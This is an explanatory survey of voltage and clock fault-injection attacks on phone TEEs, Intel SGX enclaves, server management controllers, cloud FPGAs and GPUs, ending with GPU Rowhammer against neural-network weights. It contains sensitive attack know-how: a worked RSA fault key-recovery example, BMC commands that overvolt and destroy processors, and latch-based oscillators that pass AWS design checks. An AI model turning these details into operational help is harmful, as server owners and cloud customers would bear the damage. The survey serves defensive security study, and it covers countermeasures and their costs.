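Joy, Soh and colleagues (2024) point out in *Physical and Software Based Fault Injection Attacks Against TEEs in Mobile Devices* that TrustZone separates the secure world from the normal world independently of privilege, so root rights in the normal world give a user no extra power over code in the secure world. If kernel control is enough to extract a key, that separation has failed.

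Le Gonidec, Méndez Real and colleagues (2024) write in *Do Not Trust Power Management* that an attacker can prepare such an attack with laboratory equipment on another phone of the same model, then spread the finished code as malware. But chips differ in how far their clock and voltage can be pushed before they fail, and these limits change with age and temperature, so code tuned on one phone may need further tuning on the next.

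In their slides, Tang and colleagues say that CLKSCREW affects hundreds of millions of devices. They carried out the complete attacks only on the Nexus 6, but also found that the regulators of the Nexus 6P and Pixel accepted unstable settings. Unstable settings don't always produce useful faults. Le Gonidec and colleagues report that on the Exynos 5422 and Kirin 960 phone processors, researchers only managed to disrupt the system. On some chips, the range between normal operation and a crash is too narrow for an attacker to hit with the available voltage steps.

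### VoltJockey: lowering the voltage instead

In 2019 Qiu and colleagues published VoltJockey, which attacked the same phone model by lowering the voltage while keeping the frequency constant during the fault. All four cores share the voltage supply, so the drop also reaches the core that runs the attack code. That code can still run correctly on a core with a slow clock, because the timing condition lets that core tolerate a voltage at which a core with a fast clock makes mistakes.

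VoltJockey also needed root access and had the same two goals as CLKSCREW. According to *Physical Fault Injection and Side-Channel Attacks on Mobile Devices* (2021), it succeeded in 4.6% of attempts against an RSA signature check and 2.2% against AES. These rates don't show whether VoltJockey worked better than CLKSCREW, because it attacked reference versions of the two algorithms. The researchers never released their code, which makes the results harder to check.

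Voltage faults are less precise than clock faults because a voltage regulator takes much longer to change its output than a clock circuit does. Le Gonidec and colleagues write that voltage faults are reportedly harder to prevent, however. The VoltJockey team and other researchers soon attacked SGX by lowering the voltage of Intel processors.

### Fixes and their costs

Tang and colleagues found no single bug to fix. There was a good engineering reason for each of the features involved: kernel control of the clock, flexible regulators and shared cores. The companies the researchers informed reproduced the fault within three weeks and began working on countermeasures.

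The most direct fix is to take away the kernel's control over the regulators. Le Gonidec and colleagues consider this simple and effective against attacks through DVFS, with no loss of speed. But the phone uses more energy, because it is limited to the maker's approved pairs of frequency and voltage, which leave a generous safety margin. In one study they cite, running a processor slightly below the approved voltages improved its efficiency by 11%, and by up to 20.8% when the software was designed for it. The kernel might also have other, undocumented ways to change the settings.

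Regulators could instead refuse unsafe combinations, but manufacturers learn a chip's real limits only by testing it after production, and even chips from the same silicon wafer differ. A fixed limit also might not suit every product that uses the same regulator, such as the Nexus 6 and Samsung's Galaxy Note 4.

Researchers have proposed several other defences:

| Defence | Cost | Weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
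| A kernel module keeps checking the voltage and frequency | 0.28% slower on average in a standard benchmark | A fault may occur between two checks, and an attacker can remove the module, though attestation can reveal this |
| A small extra processor beside each core blocks settings that it predicts are unstable | 10.5 mW for each extra processor | Existing phones can't get it because it needs new hardware |
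| Trusted code gets its own regulators | More hardware and a larger, more complex secure world | Nobody has published a working version |
| The app runs AES twice and compares the results | 34% slower, with 12% more code | The researchers who measured the cost did not test it against real attacks |
| Trusted code adds random delays | Slower trusted code | Gives little protection if the attacker can follow the code's progress through the cache |

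ARM recommends that phone and chip makers stop the kernel from controlling clock and voltage directly and independently. It also suggests that trusted firmware check the settings the kernel requests. As of 2024, Le Gonidec and colleagues knew of no public document showing that makers such as Qualcomm or Samsung had followed this advice. Some may have done so without announcing it, but phone owners have no easy way to find out.

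## Plundervolt: undervolting Intel's protected enclaves

In 2019 researchers caused errors inside SGX enclaves by using a register in Intel's Core processors that shifts the voltage away from the value Intel tested. PCs had seemed safer than phones from attacks like CLKSCREW because Intel's processors normally run at tested pairs of frequency and voltage, and they detect and correct many hardware errors themselves.

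### A voltage register open to root

The register, number 0x150, is one of many settings registers that only the kernel can change. On Linux, root can write to them by loading a standard kernel module. Intel never documented what 0x150 does, but its own overclocking program uses it, as does ThrottleStop, a popular tuning tool. Other people had already worked out the format, in which software specifies which part of the chip to adjust and how far to move its voltage from the normal level, in steps of about a millivolt.

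On an ordinary PC this is not a security hole, because root can already read every program's memory and gains nothing by making the processor miscalculate. Murdock and colleagues found that the register also worked on Intel processors without SGX, but did not consider it a threat there.

SGX's threat model includes attackers with root access, because enclaves are supposed to keep secrets even from whoever controls the operating system. If an attacker with root access can corrupt an enclave's calculations, that protection fails, even though the attacker has used only the rights that root is supposed to have.

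The attacker must control the host itself, for example as the cloud provider, a dishonest administrator or an intruder who has taken over the hypervisor. Root access inside a rented virtual machine is not enough, because a guest could use the register only if the hypervisor gave it direct access to undocumented registers, and Murdock and colleagues found no real configuration that did.

### Errors that memory encryption can't catch

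SGX encrypts an enclave's data in main memory and checks its integrity. If Rowhammer flips a bit there, the check fails and the machine halts, so the attacker can crash the computer but can't make the enclave use a wrong value.

Undervolting (lowering the voltage below its normal level) corrupts a result while it is still inside the processor. The processor then encrypts the wrong result and calculates an integrity check for it, so the check succeeds when the enclave reads the value back.

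The attack code fixes the processor's frequency, lowers the voltage just before it calls the enclave, and restores the voltage when the enclave returns. The cores share one voltage supply, so the attacker's own code also has to keep running at the reduced voltage. The voltage takes time to drop. In one test, a reduction of 100 mV took between 500,000 and a million ticks of the processor's time counter to take effect. To handle this delay, the attacker can read the current voltage from another register and enter the enclave only when it is low enough.

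The attacker lowers the voltage a millivolt at a time until calculations go wrong. Errors appeared at reductions of 100 to 260 mV, depending on the chip, its frequency and its temperature.

### Multiplications fail first

Murdock and colleagues tested nine chips with SGX, covering six laptop and desktop models from several generations, and all nine were vulnerable. They also tested an older Xeon server processor without SGX, but writing to the register did not change its voltage. Their experiments therefore don't show whether servers with SGX were vulnerable.

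In Plundervolt's experiments, undervolting corrupted multiplications and the special instructions that Intel processors have for AES encryption, but not additions, subtractions, shifts or simple logical operations. The likely reason is the timing condition that CLKSCREW exploited, since signals have further to travel through a multiplier than through an adder.

The errors were surprisingly regular. Usually, either one to five neighbouring bits flipped or all the highest bits did. When one test program repeatedly multiplied the same two numbers, every wrong result differed from the right one in the same single bit. The order of the numbers also mattered. Multiplying 524,288 by 4 sometimes gave a wrong answer, but multiplying 4 by 524,288 never did.

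Errors were also rare at voltages the machine could tolerate. On one chip, a reduction of 130 mV produced an error within a billion multiplications, and 141 mV produced one within a million. With only 100,000 multiplications, the machine crashed at a reduction of 161 mV before any gave a wrong result. Chips of the same model also differed, with two crashing at around 160 mV below normal and a third remaining stable down to about 250 mV.

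### How one faulty signature reveals an RSA key

Signing with RSA means raising the message to a secret power d and keeping the remainder after dividing by n, the product of two secret primes. Anyone can check the signature by raising it to the public power e, which should give back the message. To sign about four times faster, most software does the calculation separately for each prime and combines the two results, but an error in just one of them reveals the primes.

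If n = 5 × 11 = 55 and e = 3, the secret power is 7. For the message 2, 2⁷ = 128, which leaves a remainder of 18 when divided by 55. The fast method gets the same answer from two smaller calculations. Dividing 128 by 5 leaves 3, and by 11 leaves 7. The only number below 55 with both remainders is 18.

Now suppose a fault changes the second remainder from 7 to 8:

| Step | Correct | With the fault |
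| --- | --- | --- |
| Remainder modulo 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Remainder modulo 11 | 7 | 8 |
| Combined signature | 18 | 8 |
| Signature cubed, minus the message | 5,830 | 510 |
| Greatest common divisor with 55 | 55 | 5 |

The faulty signature is still correct modulo 5 but wrong modulo 11, so 8³ − 2 = 510 is a multiple of 5 but not of 11. Therefore gcd(510, 55) = 5, one of the secret primes, and dividing 55 by 5 gives the other. Finding a greatest common divisor is fast even for numbers with hundreds of digits. The attacker needs only the message, the public key and one faulty signature.

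Murdock and colleagues tried this on Intel's own cryptographic library running in a test enclave. At first they kept the voltage low for the whole calculation, and the results were useless, presumably because both halves of the calculation were wrong. They then ran a second thread outside the enclave that restored the voltage a third of the way through. With that change, they could recover the private key from a single faulty result.

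### AES keys and a pointer that leaves the enclave

Plundervolt attacked AES with the same differential fault analysis as CLKSCREW, but against Intel's AES instructions instead of a textbook program. Undervolting flipped a single bit in the output of one of the cipher's ten rounds, which suits this analysis well. Given a correct and a faulty encryption of the same message, with the fault in the eighth round, a computer could find the key after about 4.3 billion trial encryptions. The whole attack took a couple of minutes. The enclave was again a simple one built for the test, but Intel's SGX development kit uses these instructions too, including when enclaves encrypt data for storage.

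Cryptographic code can check its results, so defenders might hope to protect only that code. Murdock and colleagues therefore looked for a fault that would break a program unrelated to encryption.

To find entry i in a list, a program multiplies i by the size of an entry and adds the result to the address where the list starts. The researchers built an enclave, loosely based on one of Intel's, that decides which other enclaves may run by checking their authors against a list of approved authors, with 33 bytes per entry. In one example, the enclave multiplied 527,670 by 33 and should have got 17,413,110. Undervolting flipped the highest bits and some lower ones, which changed the product to about −519 million.

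The enclave then tried to read the entry from an address about 519 MB before the start of its list, in ordinary memory outside the enclave. Nothing was stored there, so the operating system, which the attacker controls, had to supply the missing page. The attacker supplied a page with a fake entry, and the enclave accepted the attacker as an approved author. The same multiplication usually failed in the same way, so the attacker could work out in advance where to put the entry.

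This usually worked within 100 attempts, but the conditions favoured the attack. The list needed about 530,000 entries, because multiplications of smaller numbers rarely failed before the machine crashed. Entry sizes that are powers of two would have been safe, since compilers replace those multiplications with shifts. The test enclave reported which entry it was checking, though an attacker could probably learn this by watching the enclave's memory use. The experiment is good evidence that undervolting can break bug-free code, but it doesn't show how many real enclaves have a suitable multiplication.

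### V0LTpwn: corrupting vector instructions

In *V0LTpwn*, Kenjar, Frassetto and colleagues (2019) used the same register to attack enclaves on three Intel desktop processors. They corrupted vector instructions, which process several values at once. Errors appeared when a vector addition or logical operation was followed by an instruction that copied the result to memory. Murdock and colleagues had found no errors in the ordinary versions of these operations, so one study's list of safe instructions is not a reliable basis for a defence.

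Kenjar and colleagues put more effort into making errors likely. They moved other programs off the enclave's core, which could run two threads at once, and ran a demanding loop on the second thread. The loop heated the core and competed with the enclave for its circuits. They also had to avoid errors that the processor would detect and correct. As they lowered the voltage, corrected errors came first, then undetected ones, and finally crashes. The useful setting was only about 5 mV, or one step of the voltage regulator, above the point where the system became unstable.

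In a simple test enclave, they changed which branch of the program ran in up to 99% of attempts. They also targeted Intel's SGX version of the OpenSSL library while it calculated an HMAC, a code that shows whether someone has altered a message. They report success rates of up to 34% on one processor and 99% on another. The best cores averaged about 20% and 96% over five runs, and some other cores produced almost no errors. An attacker therefore has to test the cores of the target machine, but can do the riskier search for a suitable voltage on another processor of the same model.

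The HMAC test counted an attack as a success if the enclave calculated a wrong code. Kenjar and colleagues did not use these errors to recover a key or get a forged message accepted, so Plundervolt is stronger evidence that undervolting can reveal an enclave's secrets. V0LTpwn shows that an attacker can cause errors much more reliably than Plundervolt's long loops of multiplications suggest.

### Locking the register

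Murdock and colleagues reported their attack to Intel in June 2019. Intel confirmed it and tracked the vulnerability, including the V0LTpwn findings, as CVE-2019-11157. Intel's fix included new firmware that let computer makers disable the register at startup and an update to the processor's internal code that added the register's status to SGX attestation.

The second part is necessary because the attacker may own the machine. A dishonest cloud provider could leave the register enabled, and the customer would have no way to detect this remotely. With the update, Intel's attestation service reports "CONFIGURATION NEEDED" for such a machine, and the customer can refuse to send it any secrets. The processor also derives different keys depending on whether the firmware disabled the register at startup, so an attacker who restarts the machine with the register enabled can't use the keys that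 protected the enclave's stored data before the restart.

The fix depends on customers checking the attestation, because not all firmware locked the register. Chen and colleagues installed the latest firmware on three test machines. Those with ASRock and MSI boards still allowed undervolting, while Intel's small PC had a new option to turn undervolting off. Dell removed undervolting from some computers without offering a choice.

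Disabling undervolting annoyed people who used it to keep their laptops cool. Kenjar and colleagues cite a study that found safe undervolting could make Intel processors up to 20% more energy-efficient. Some online guides advised owners to restore the old firmware, which would leave any enclaves on those machines exposed.

Murdock and colleagues had recommended disabling the register but worried that other power-management features might allow similar attacks. They considered two ways to keep undervolting available. The processor could restore the normal voltage whenever it enters an enclave, but code on another core could lower it again afterwards. Intel could instead permit only safe voltages, but these differ from chip to chip, as they do on phones.

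### VoltPillager: sending the commands by wire

The register is only one way to control the voltage. On recent Intel machines, the processor gets its power from a voltage regulator, a separate chip on the motherboard. The processor sets the voltage by sending the regulator short messages over three wires. The protocol has no authentication, so the regulator cannot verify where a message came from.

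Chen and colleagues connected their $30 controller to two of these wires and sent their own messages. They had to keep these messages brief, because the processor froze in less than a second if its own messages could not get through. On Intel's small PC, they repeated Plundervolt's RSA attack and recovered the key even though the register was disabled, because their attack did not use it.

The researchers also attacked an enclave they had not written, a file-encryption sample from Microsoft's Open Enclave project. On a different machine, they caused a suitable error within 15 seconds and then found the AES key with about two minutes of computing. This attack is more convincing than the tests on purpose-built enclaves, although the sample let the attacker request the same encryption as often as needed, and a commercial enclave might not.

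Direct control of the regulator made the attack more precise. The researchers could corrupt a multiplication in a loop of 1,680 rounds, whereas Plundervolt had needed more than 100,000. In another test, three quarters of the errors fell within 300 rounds of the same point in the loop. They also discovered a new kind of error, in which a program stores a new value but the next instruction still gets the old one. They later reproduced this error with software alone on a laptop without Intel's fix, and used it to make an enclave write to parts of a list that its code should not have changed.

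Intel declined to address VoltPillager. It called physical tampering out of scope and told Chen and colleagues that it had not designed the fix for CVE-2019-11157 to stop hardware attacks. The fix still helps customers who use SGX to protect against remote intruders, but those who use it to protect against the cloud provider have to trust the provider's staff not to open the case. Later physical attacks on enclaves also exploited the exclusion of physical tampering.

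Authenticating the messages would not solve the problem, since an attacker could replace the regulator. Chen and colleagues suggest building voltage monitors into future processors, like those already in smartcards. Physical access may not be necessary on every machine, because some motherboards, mostly for servers and gaming PCs, have a second connection to the regulator, which the later attack PMFault used from software.

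### Minefield: traps inside the enclave's code

Enclave developers can make their code check for errors, though they can't change the processor or the motherboard. For RSA, the enclave can verify each signature before releasing it, which takes little computation because the public exponent is usually small. Some libraries already do this. Protecting a whole program is harder, since even a minimal enclave built with Intel's kit contains 23 multiplications in its supporting code.

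*Minefield* (Kogler, Gruss and Schwarz, 2022) describes a compiler that adds these checks automatically. It scatters extra multiplications, called traps, among the program's normal instructions. The traps alternate between two registers that should end up holding the same value, and the program regularly compares them. If the values differ, the processor has made an error, and the enclave can stop before the attacker benefits from it.

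Traps work only if an attacker is likely to corrupt one along with the real target. To find the best trap, Kogler and colleagues tested 1,258 instructions and variants on five Intel processors. In 92.1% of the cases where some instruction failed, ordinary multiplication failed too. They also found that undervolting lasted at least 57.8 µs, or about 57,800 clock cycles at 1 GHz, so an attacker can't lower the voltage for the target instruction alone.

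Minefield stopped the known attacks in 99% of cases with roughly three traps for every four normal instructions. The protected enclave took about two and a half times as long to run, while other programs were unaffected. Kogler and colleagues consider this better than Intel's fix of disabling the register, because owners can keep undervolting their machines. Their argument is good for a laptop that rarely runs an enclave, but on a server that does most of its work in enclaves, Intel's fix slows the work much less.

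Minefield should also work against VoltPillager, which Intel's fix does not stop. Kogler and colleagues assume that lowering the voltage causes the same errors whether the command comes from software or over a wire. VoltPillager's voltage drops can be shorter, at 10 to 20 µs, but even 10 µs is 20,000 clock cycles at 2 GHz. An attacker who could pause the enclave after every instruction and lower the voltage for just one of them would be a bigger danger. Researchers can already pause enclaves this way, but when Kogler and colleagues tried to combine the pausing with undervolting, the system tended to freeze.

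Stopping 99% of attempts is also not enough if the attacker can keep trying. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of escaping detection, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts escapes is about 63%. The enclave therefore has to stop restarting after several errors, but it can't keep a reliable count of them on a machine the attacker controls. Intel provided counters for this purpose, but an attacker could erase them by reinstalling Intel's software or removing the motherboard's battery. The developer would need a trusted server elsewhere to keep count.

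## Voltage faults through server management chips and shared accelerators

Intel's fix for Plundervolt disabled a register inside the processor, but on some servers, software can still change the processor's voltage through a separate management chip. Researchers have also caused voltage faults in accelerators, including graphics processors and the reconfigurable chips that some cloud companies rent out.

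### PMFault: the server's management controller

Servers usually have a baseboard management controller (BMC), a small computer on the motherboard with its own operating system and network connection. Administrators use it to monitor or restart the server remotely, even when the main processor has crashed. *PMFault* (Chen and Oswald, 2023) studied a widely used Supermicro motherboard, the X11SSL-CF. On this board, a set of wires called the PMBus connects the BMC to the processor's voltage regulator. A short sequence of PMBus commands makes the regulator supply a different voltage from the one the processor sets.

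The processor can send these commands itself, but it froze as soon as the new voltage took effect and so could not restore the original voltage. Chen and Oswald therefore sent them from the BMC. An attacker with root rights on the server can do this without a BMC password, by using ipmitool, a standard administration program, to pass the commands through the BMC, or by installing modified BMC firmware. The modified firmware could be installed because the board did not check updates properly. An attacker without root can install it over the management network, but needs a valid BMC login.

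The register that Plundervolt used to lower the voltage had no effect on the one server processor that Murdock and colleagues tried. Chen and Oswald used the BMC instead to repeat Plundervolt's RSA attack on a Xeon server processor with SGX. In 253 attempts over about nine hours, they caused 194 errors, and 66 of these revealed the enclave's private key, a success rate of 26%, or about one success every eight minutes. Customers cannot detect the attack through SGX attestation, because it does not cover the BMC or its firmware.

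The attacker can also destroy the processor. The regulator normally sets the voltage in steps of 5 mV, but a command switches it to steps of 10 mV, which raises the maximum to about 3 V. Intel specifies at most 1.52 V for this processor. Chen and Oswald turned off the regulator's overcurrent protection and raised the voltage to about 2.84 V for a millisecond. After they did this twice, the server could not start. They destroyed a second, identical processor and then stopped, for "environmental and financial reasons".

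They suggest that criminals could threaten to destroy a company's processors unless it paid a ransom. Companies that rent out whole physical servers may also be exposed, because their customers normally have root access and would not have to break in first.

The results on other boards varied:

| Motherboard | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Supermicro X11SSL-CF | Enclave keys recovered, two processors destroyed |
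| Supermicro X11SPG-TF and X11SSE-F | Crashed by lowering the voltage; destruction not attempted |
| ASRock E3C246D4I-2T | Regulator switched off; someone had to disconnect the power to restart the server |
| Supermicro X12DPi-NT6 | No attack found |

Supermicro designed the X12 board before Chen and Oswald reported the problem. The board verifies signatures on BMC firmware and filters PMBus commands, and its processor has no connection to the regulator's bus. Intel found that its own server boards were not vulnerable but did not comment on the consequences for SGX.

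PMFault gave the attacker the same control as VoltPillager without anyone opening the case. It still required root or a BMC login, and it was not very precise, since the researchers lowered the voltage until an error appeared. They tested individual servers with standard hardware, not a commercial cloud.

Chen and Oswald recommend voltage regulators with a fixed upper limit, which would prevent the destruction of processors. Protecting enclaves is harder. Two jumpers on the X11SSL-CF, which its manual doesn't mention, can disconnect the regulator from the PMBus, but a remote customer can't check how the provider has set them. Chen and Oswald therefore want Intel to monitor the voltage inside the processor package or build the regulator into it.

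### How one FPGA customer can lower another's voltage

A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) is a chip whose circuits the customer designs. It contains thousands of small lookup tables that can each act as a few logic gates, and the customer loads a file called a bitstream to configure and connect them. Amazon and Alibaba rent out FPGAs for demanding tasks such as running neural networks. Researchers and companies have proposed dividing one FPGA among several customers, or tenants, to use it more fully. The tenants' circuits would have separate signal wires but share a power supply.

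When circuits on the chip draw current, the supply voltage drops by

V_drop = I·R + L·(di/dt),

where I is the current, R the resistance of the supply wiring and L its inductance. The last factor, di/dt, is how quickly the current changes, and on modern chips this matters more than the steady current. A tenant can therefore lower the voltage for everyone by making many circuit elements start switching at the same moment.

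Attackers usually do this with ring oscillators. In the simplest kind, an inverter's output feeds back into its own input, so it keeps switching between 0 and 1. The attacker turns thousands of these oscillators on and off together, and the resulting voltage drop can cause the same kind of timing error in a neighbour's circuit as in CLKSCREW.

Krautter, Gnad and Tahoori used this method to steal AES keys in their 2018 paper *FPGAhammer*. Gnad and others had already crashed FPGAs with oscillators that took up only 12% of the chip's logic, but those chips failed before producing any usable errors. *FPGAhammer* avoided this by adjusting how fast the oscillators turn on and off, what share of the time they are on, and how long to wait after an encryption begins. On one board model, it usually worked best to turn them on and off 1.16 million times per second and keep them on 56% of the time.

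The attacker recovers the key with differential fault analysis, as in CLKSCREW, but doesn't need the victim's code to report where each fault landed, because the encrypted output reveals it. A one-byte error just before the ninth round changes exactly four bytes of the output, so a program can adjust the settings until that pattern appears. Eight suitable pairs of correct and faulty results are enough to calculate the key.

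Krautter and colleagues tested 5,000 random keys on each of three boards with the same Intel chip. They recovered the full key in 95.6%, 87.9% and 95.7% of cases. The victim's circuit had passed the design software's timing checks, so careless design did not cause the errors. However, the attacker's oscillators took up roughly 30% to 50% of the chip's lookup tables, and too many oscillators made the faults less precise.

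The attacker in FPGAhammer needed no administrator rights, only permission to load a circuit onto the same chip as the victim. Because the two circuits shared a power supply, the attacker's circuit could cause faults in the victim's. But the researchers tested this on laboratory boards, where they had placed both circuits themselves.

### Getting past the cloud provider's checks

Amazon's cloud division, AWS, does not let customers load a bitstream directly. According to its *Amazon FPGA Images (AFIs) Guide*, AWS creates the final, signed image from design files that customers submit. AWS refuses to build an image if the design contains a combinational loop, such as a ring oscillator. A combinational loop is a path that leads back to its starting point without passing through a storage element.

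The ban also affects harmless designs. In the forum thread *ERROR*, AWS confirmed the ban in 2019 to a customer who wanted to use a ready-made component containing ring oscillators. When DjordjeM asked about the ban in *Combinatorial Loop*, one person replied that even a loop that is normally off could become active by accident, for example if radiation flipped a bit.

Attackers can lower the voltage without a combinational loop. Alam, Tajik and colleagues (2019), in *RAM-Jam*, used the FPGA's built-in memory, which has two ports so that two parts of a circuit can access it at once. If the ports write opposite values to the same cell, the conflict draws extra current, which heats the chip and lowers its voltage. Later papers differ on what RAM-Jam attacked. Krautter, Gnad and Tahoori (2021), in *Secure sharing of FPGAs in the Cloud*, write that such collisions can cause errors in simple logic.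 Luo, Gongye and colleagues (2021), in *DeepStrike*, describe RAM-Jam as an attack on a neural network by someone with full knowledge of the network and its implementation. Neither account mentions a test of RAM-Jam on a commercial cloud.

Luo and colleagues wanted to attack a neural network without that knowledge. One part of their circuit is a sensor that measures how far a signal gets along a chain of 128 elements in a fixed time. The signal passes about 90 elements at normal voltage, and fewer when the victim's circuit draws more power. Different neural network layers produce different patterns, so the attacker can tell when a particular layer is running.

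The other part consists of oscillators with a latch, a simple storage element, in each loop. The loops still oscillate but pass the design check. The oscillators filled about 15% of the chip's logic and switched on for 10 ns at a time.

The attack targeted LeNet-5, a small network that recognizes handwritten digits with 96.17% accuracy when there is no interference. Inducing 4,500 voltage drops during the second convolutional layer, which performs many multiplications, reduced accuracy by up to 14%. The same number of drops at random times reduced it less. Multiplication circuits were especially vulnerable because they often run at twice the clock rate of the rest of the chip, which leaves less spare time for each calculation to finish.

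DeepStrike used a sensor built from the FPGA's own logic in place of the measuring equipment an attacker would use at a bench. Luo and colleagues ran it on a PYNQ-Z1 laboratory board and left testing on commercial clouds to future work. In 2018, Krautter and colleagues had failed to disturb a properly timed circuit on the same board model, and suspected they had not found the right settings. DeepStrike's results support that explanation, because the attack caused errors in a multiplication circuit that had passed the timing check.

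A provider could also ban latches in loops, but attackers can use circuits that look useful. In *Remote and Stealthy Fault Attacks on Virtualized FPGAs* (2021), Krautter, Gnad and Tahoori caused faults with ordinary-looking logic, including AES modules. Gnad, Rapp and colleagues have proposed scanning customers' bitstreams for attack circuits. A scanner can look for known designs, but it can't reject every circuit that uses a lot of power, because customers rent FPGAs for heavy computation.

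Voltage sensors are usually slow to detect most attacks, according to *Hacking the Fabric* (2024), so monitoring the voltage while circuits run may not catch them in time. The paper also demonstrates an attack during partial reconfiguration, when the provider loads a new circuit into one region while the others keep running. It calls the resulting faults persistent because the error is in the loaded circuit and remains after the voltage recovers.

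The strongest protection at present is that providers might not put two customers on one FPGA. *JackHammer* (2019) called such sharing "not widely used yet". According to AWS, each FPGA in its F2 servers has one part for AWS's control logic and one for the customer's design. This leaves no room for a second customer, so an attacker has no other customer's circuit to target on the same FPGA.

A customer with a whole FPGA may still be able to crash it. *On the Security Challenges and Risks of Multi-Tenant FPGAs in the Cloud* (2020) reports that crashing Amazon's older F1 FPGAs with oscillators is considered feasible. According to *Security of Cloud FPGAs* (2020), someone has to turn the chip's power off and on by hand after such a crash.

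Some chips also combine an FPGA with an ordinary processor. *FPGA-to-CPU Undervolting Attacks* (2022) shows that the FPGA can lower the voltage enough to corrupt software on the processor. Gross, of the Technical University of Munich, presented a similar attack in which the attacker can reconfigure part of the FPGA but has no administrator rights. This attack does not require ring oscillators.

### Lightning: faults in NVIDIA graphics processors

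GPUs adjust their clock and voltage to the workload, much as phones do. In *Lightning*, Qiu, Sun and colleagues (2021) used these controls to corrupt neural networks on three consumer NVIDIA GPUs, the GeForce MX230, GTX 1050 and GTX 1650. Several of them had previously worked on VoltJockey. In 2020, another group had attacked AES on an AMD GPU by changing its voltage.

The attacker in Lightning controls the cloud's hypervisor, either as a dishonest provider or as an intruder. Lightning assumes that the cloud prevents the hypervisor from reading customers' memory, including GPU memory, but lets it control the GPU driver for power management. As on the Nexus 6, the driver can set a voltage and a frequency that are unsafe together.

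On the GTX 1650, lowering only the voltage or raising only the frequency usually made the GPU crash or stop responding. Lowering the voltage to 710 mV and raising the frequency 235 MHz above normal worked best. But random errors had little effect on the networks, which tolerate small errors well.

Qiu and colleagues therefore looked for the calculations where an error would do the most damage. Each layer of an image-recognition network produces a large set of numbers for the next layer. The researchers simulated flipping bits in these numbers and measured how much the network's error increased. They then tried to corrupt the ten most sensitive numbers while the network processed an image, using an automated search to adjust the voltage, frequency and timing.

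On the GTX 1650, this made a large difference:

| Network and images | Normal accuracy | Drop from random faults | Accuracy after Lightning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LeNet-5, handwritten digits | 98.2% | 4.2% | 19.9% |
| AlexNet, handwritten digits | 98.7% | 1.9% | 26.3% |
| ResNet-18, small photographs | 97.6% | 3.5% | 31.1% |
| MobileNet, faces | 98.8% | 6.8% | 26.1% |

Guessing among ten digits would be right about 10% of the time. The researchers chose the calculations separately for each image here. When they used the same choice for all images, average accuracy across the three GPUs rose from 30.8% to 37.2%, still far below normal. They also made LeNet-5 mistake a digit for one they had chosen in 67.9% of attempts.

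These results require the attacker to know more than the threat model assumes. Qiu and colleagues write that the attacker can't access the network's weights or structure, but their method simulates errors in the victim's network and runs the network to measure its timing. The attacker would need a copy of the network, which may be realistic for a public model but not for a secret one.

The attack's precision is also hard to judge, because the search adjusted the timing in steps of 1 ms, or a million clock cycles at 1 GHz. The attack may have disrupted a sensitive stretch of the calculation without hitting the chosen numbers individually.

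Lightning needs no physical access, because the driver already controls the GPU's clock and voltage. However, the attacker must control the host, which an ordinary cloud customer does not. Qiu and colleagues imitated a cloud on Windows PCs, with software containers in place of customers' virtual machines. They did not attack a commercial cloud or test data-centre GPUs.

They propose that GPUs enforce safe pairs of voltage and frequency in hardware, since a hypervisor could bypass a limit in the driver. A cheaper option is to restrict the driver so that the hypervisor can't change these settings while a customer's program is running.

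## Rowhammer on graphics processors used for AI

An attacker must control the host to corrupt a neural network with Lightning. In 2025, researchers at the University of Toronto corrupted networks using an ordinary user's program that hammered the graphics card's memory. By August 2026, the same group could use bit flips on a card to take over the computer, even with error correction switched on.

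A plug-in graphics card has its own memory, separate from the computer's main memory. NVIDIA's workstation cards and most of its consumer cards use GDDR, a type of DRAM made for graphics. Its larger data-centre cards, such as the A100 and H100, use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked DRAM chips. All successful attacks so far have been on cards with GDDR6, one generation of GDDR.

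### Why graphics memory looked safe

A Rowhammer attack has to activate a memory row many thousands of times before the neighbouring rows are next refreshed, and graphics cards seemed too slow for this. Reading a graphics card's memory takes about 300 ns, four to five times as long as on an ordinary computer. GDDR6 also refreshes every row at least once every 32 ms, compared with 64 ms for DDR3 and DDR4. A program that waits for each read before starting the next can make at most about 107,000 accesses between refreshes. If the memory has Target Row Refresh (TRR), the attacker also has to spread these accesses over many rows. With 20 rows, each gets about 5,300 activations, about half the 10,000 or so that the weakest DDR4 chips needed in earlier tests.

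The memory layout was also secret. An attacker has to know which addresses share a bank and which rows are close together. On an ordinary computer, an administrator can at least look up where a program's data is in physical memory, but on NVIDIA's cards even privileged software can't see this.

*GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) showed that the long delay was less of an obstacle than it seemed. Most of the delay comes from the trip between the processor's cores and the memory. The memory chip can open a new row in the same bank every 45 ns, so a program that waits for each memory request to finish leaves the chip idle most of the time. But a graphics processor can run thousands of threads (separate sequences of instructions) at once. It runs them in groups of 32, called warps, and all the threads in a warp carry out the same instruction at the same time.

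When the researchers used several threads in one warp, every thread had to wait for the slowest read. Using threads in eight warps let new requests arrive while others were still in progress. This produced about 620,000 activations in 32 ms, roughly seven times as many as a single thread and close to the chip's limit of about 700,000. Bypassing the cache was easy because NVIDIA's cards since the Ampere generation have an instruction that discards chosen data from it, much like clflush on a PC.

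To find rows in the same bank, the researchers timed pairs of reads, as GLitch had done on phones. The timing difference was hard to see at first because the memory chips sit at different distances from the cores, and a single read could take anywhere from 280 to 370 ns. The researchers therefore compared only addresses with similar read times. Mapping one bank took about four hours, but an attacker can reuse the map because the layout was the same after every restart when a program claimed nearly all of the card's memory.

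### GPUHammer: eight flips

Lin and colleagues hammered four banks of an RTX A6000, a popular workstation card with 48 GB of memory, for about 30 hours each and flipped eight bits in total. When they tested one of these bits more closely, it flipped only if they hammered at least 17 rows, which suggests that the chip's TRR circuit tracks 16.

The A6000 refreshes its memory every 23 ms, faster than the standard requires. With the program synchronized to the refresh commands, each of 24 rows received about 16,400 activations in that time, more than the 12,300 needed to flip a bit in the weakest cell. With 32 rows, each would have received barely 12,300, so the attack worked only within a narrow range of row counts.

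Even one of these flips could ruin a neural network. A network's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and many programs store them as 16-bit floating-point numbers with five exponent bits. If the highest exponent bit flips from 0 to 1, the weight usually becomes 65,536 (2¹⁶) times larger. The researchers tried this on five image classifiers. ResNet50's accuracy on the test images fell from 80% to below 0.1%, no better than random guessing among 1,000 labels.

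The damage depended on which bit flipped. Two of the four flips tested changed the highest exponent bit and ruined all five networks. The other two changed less significant bits and had almost no effect.

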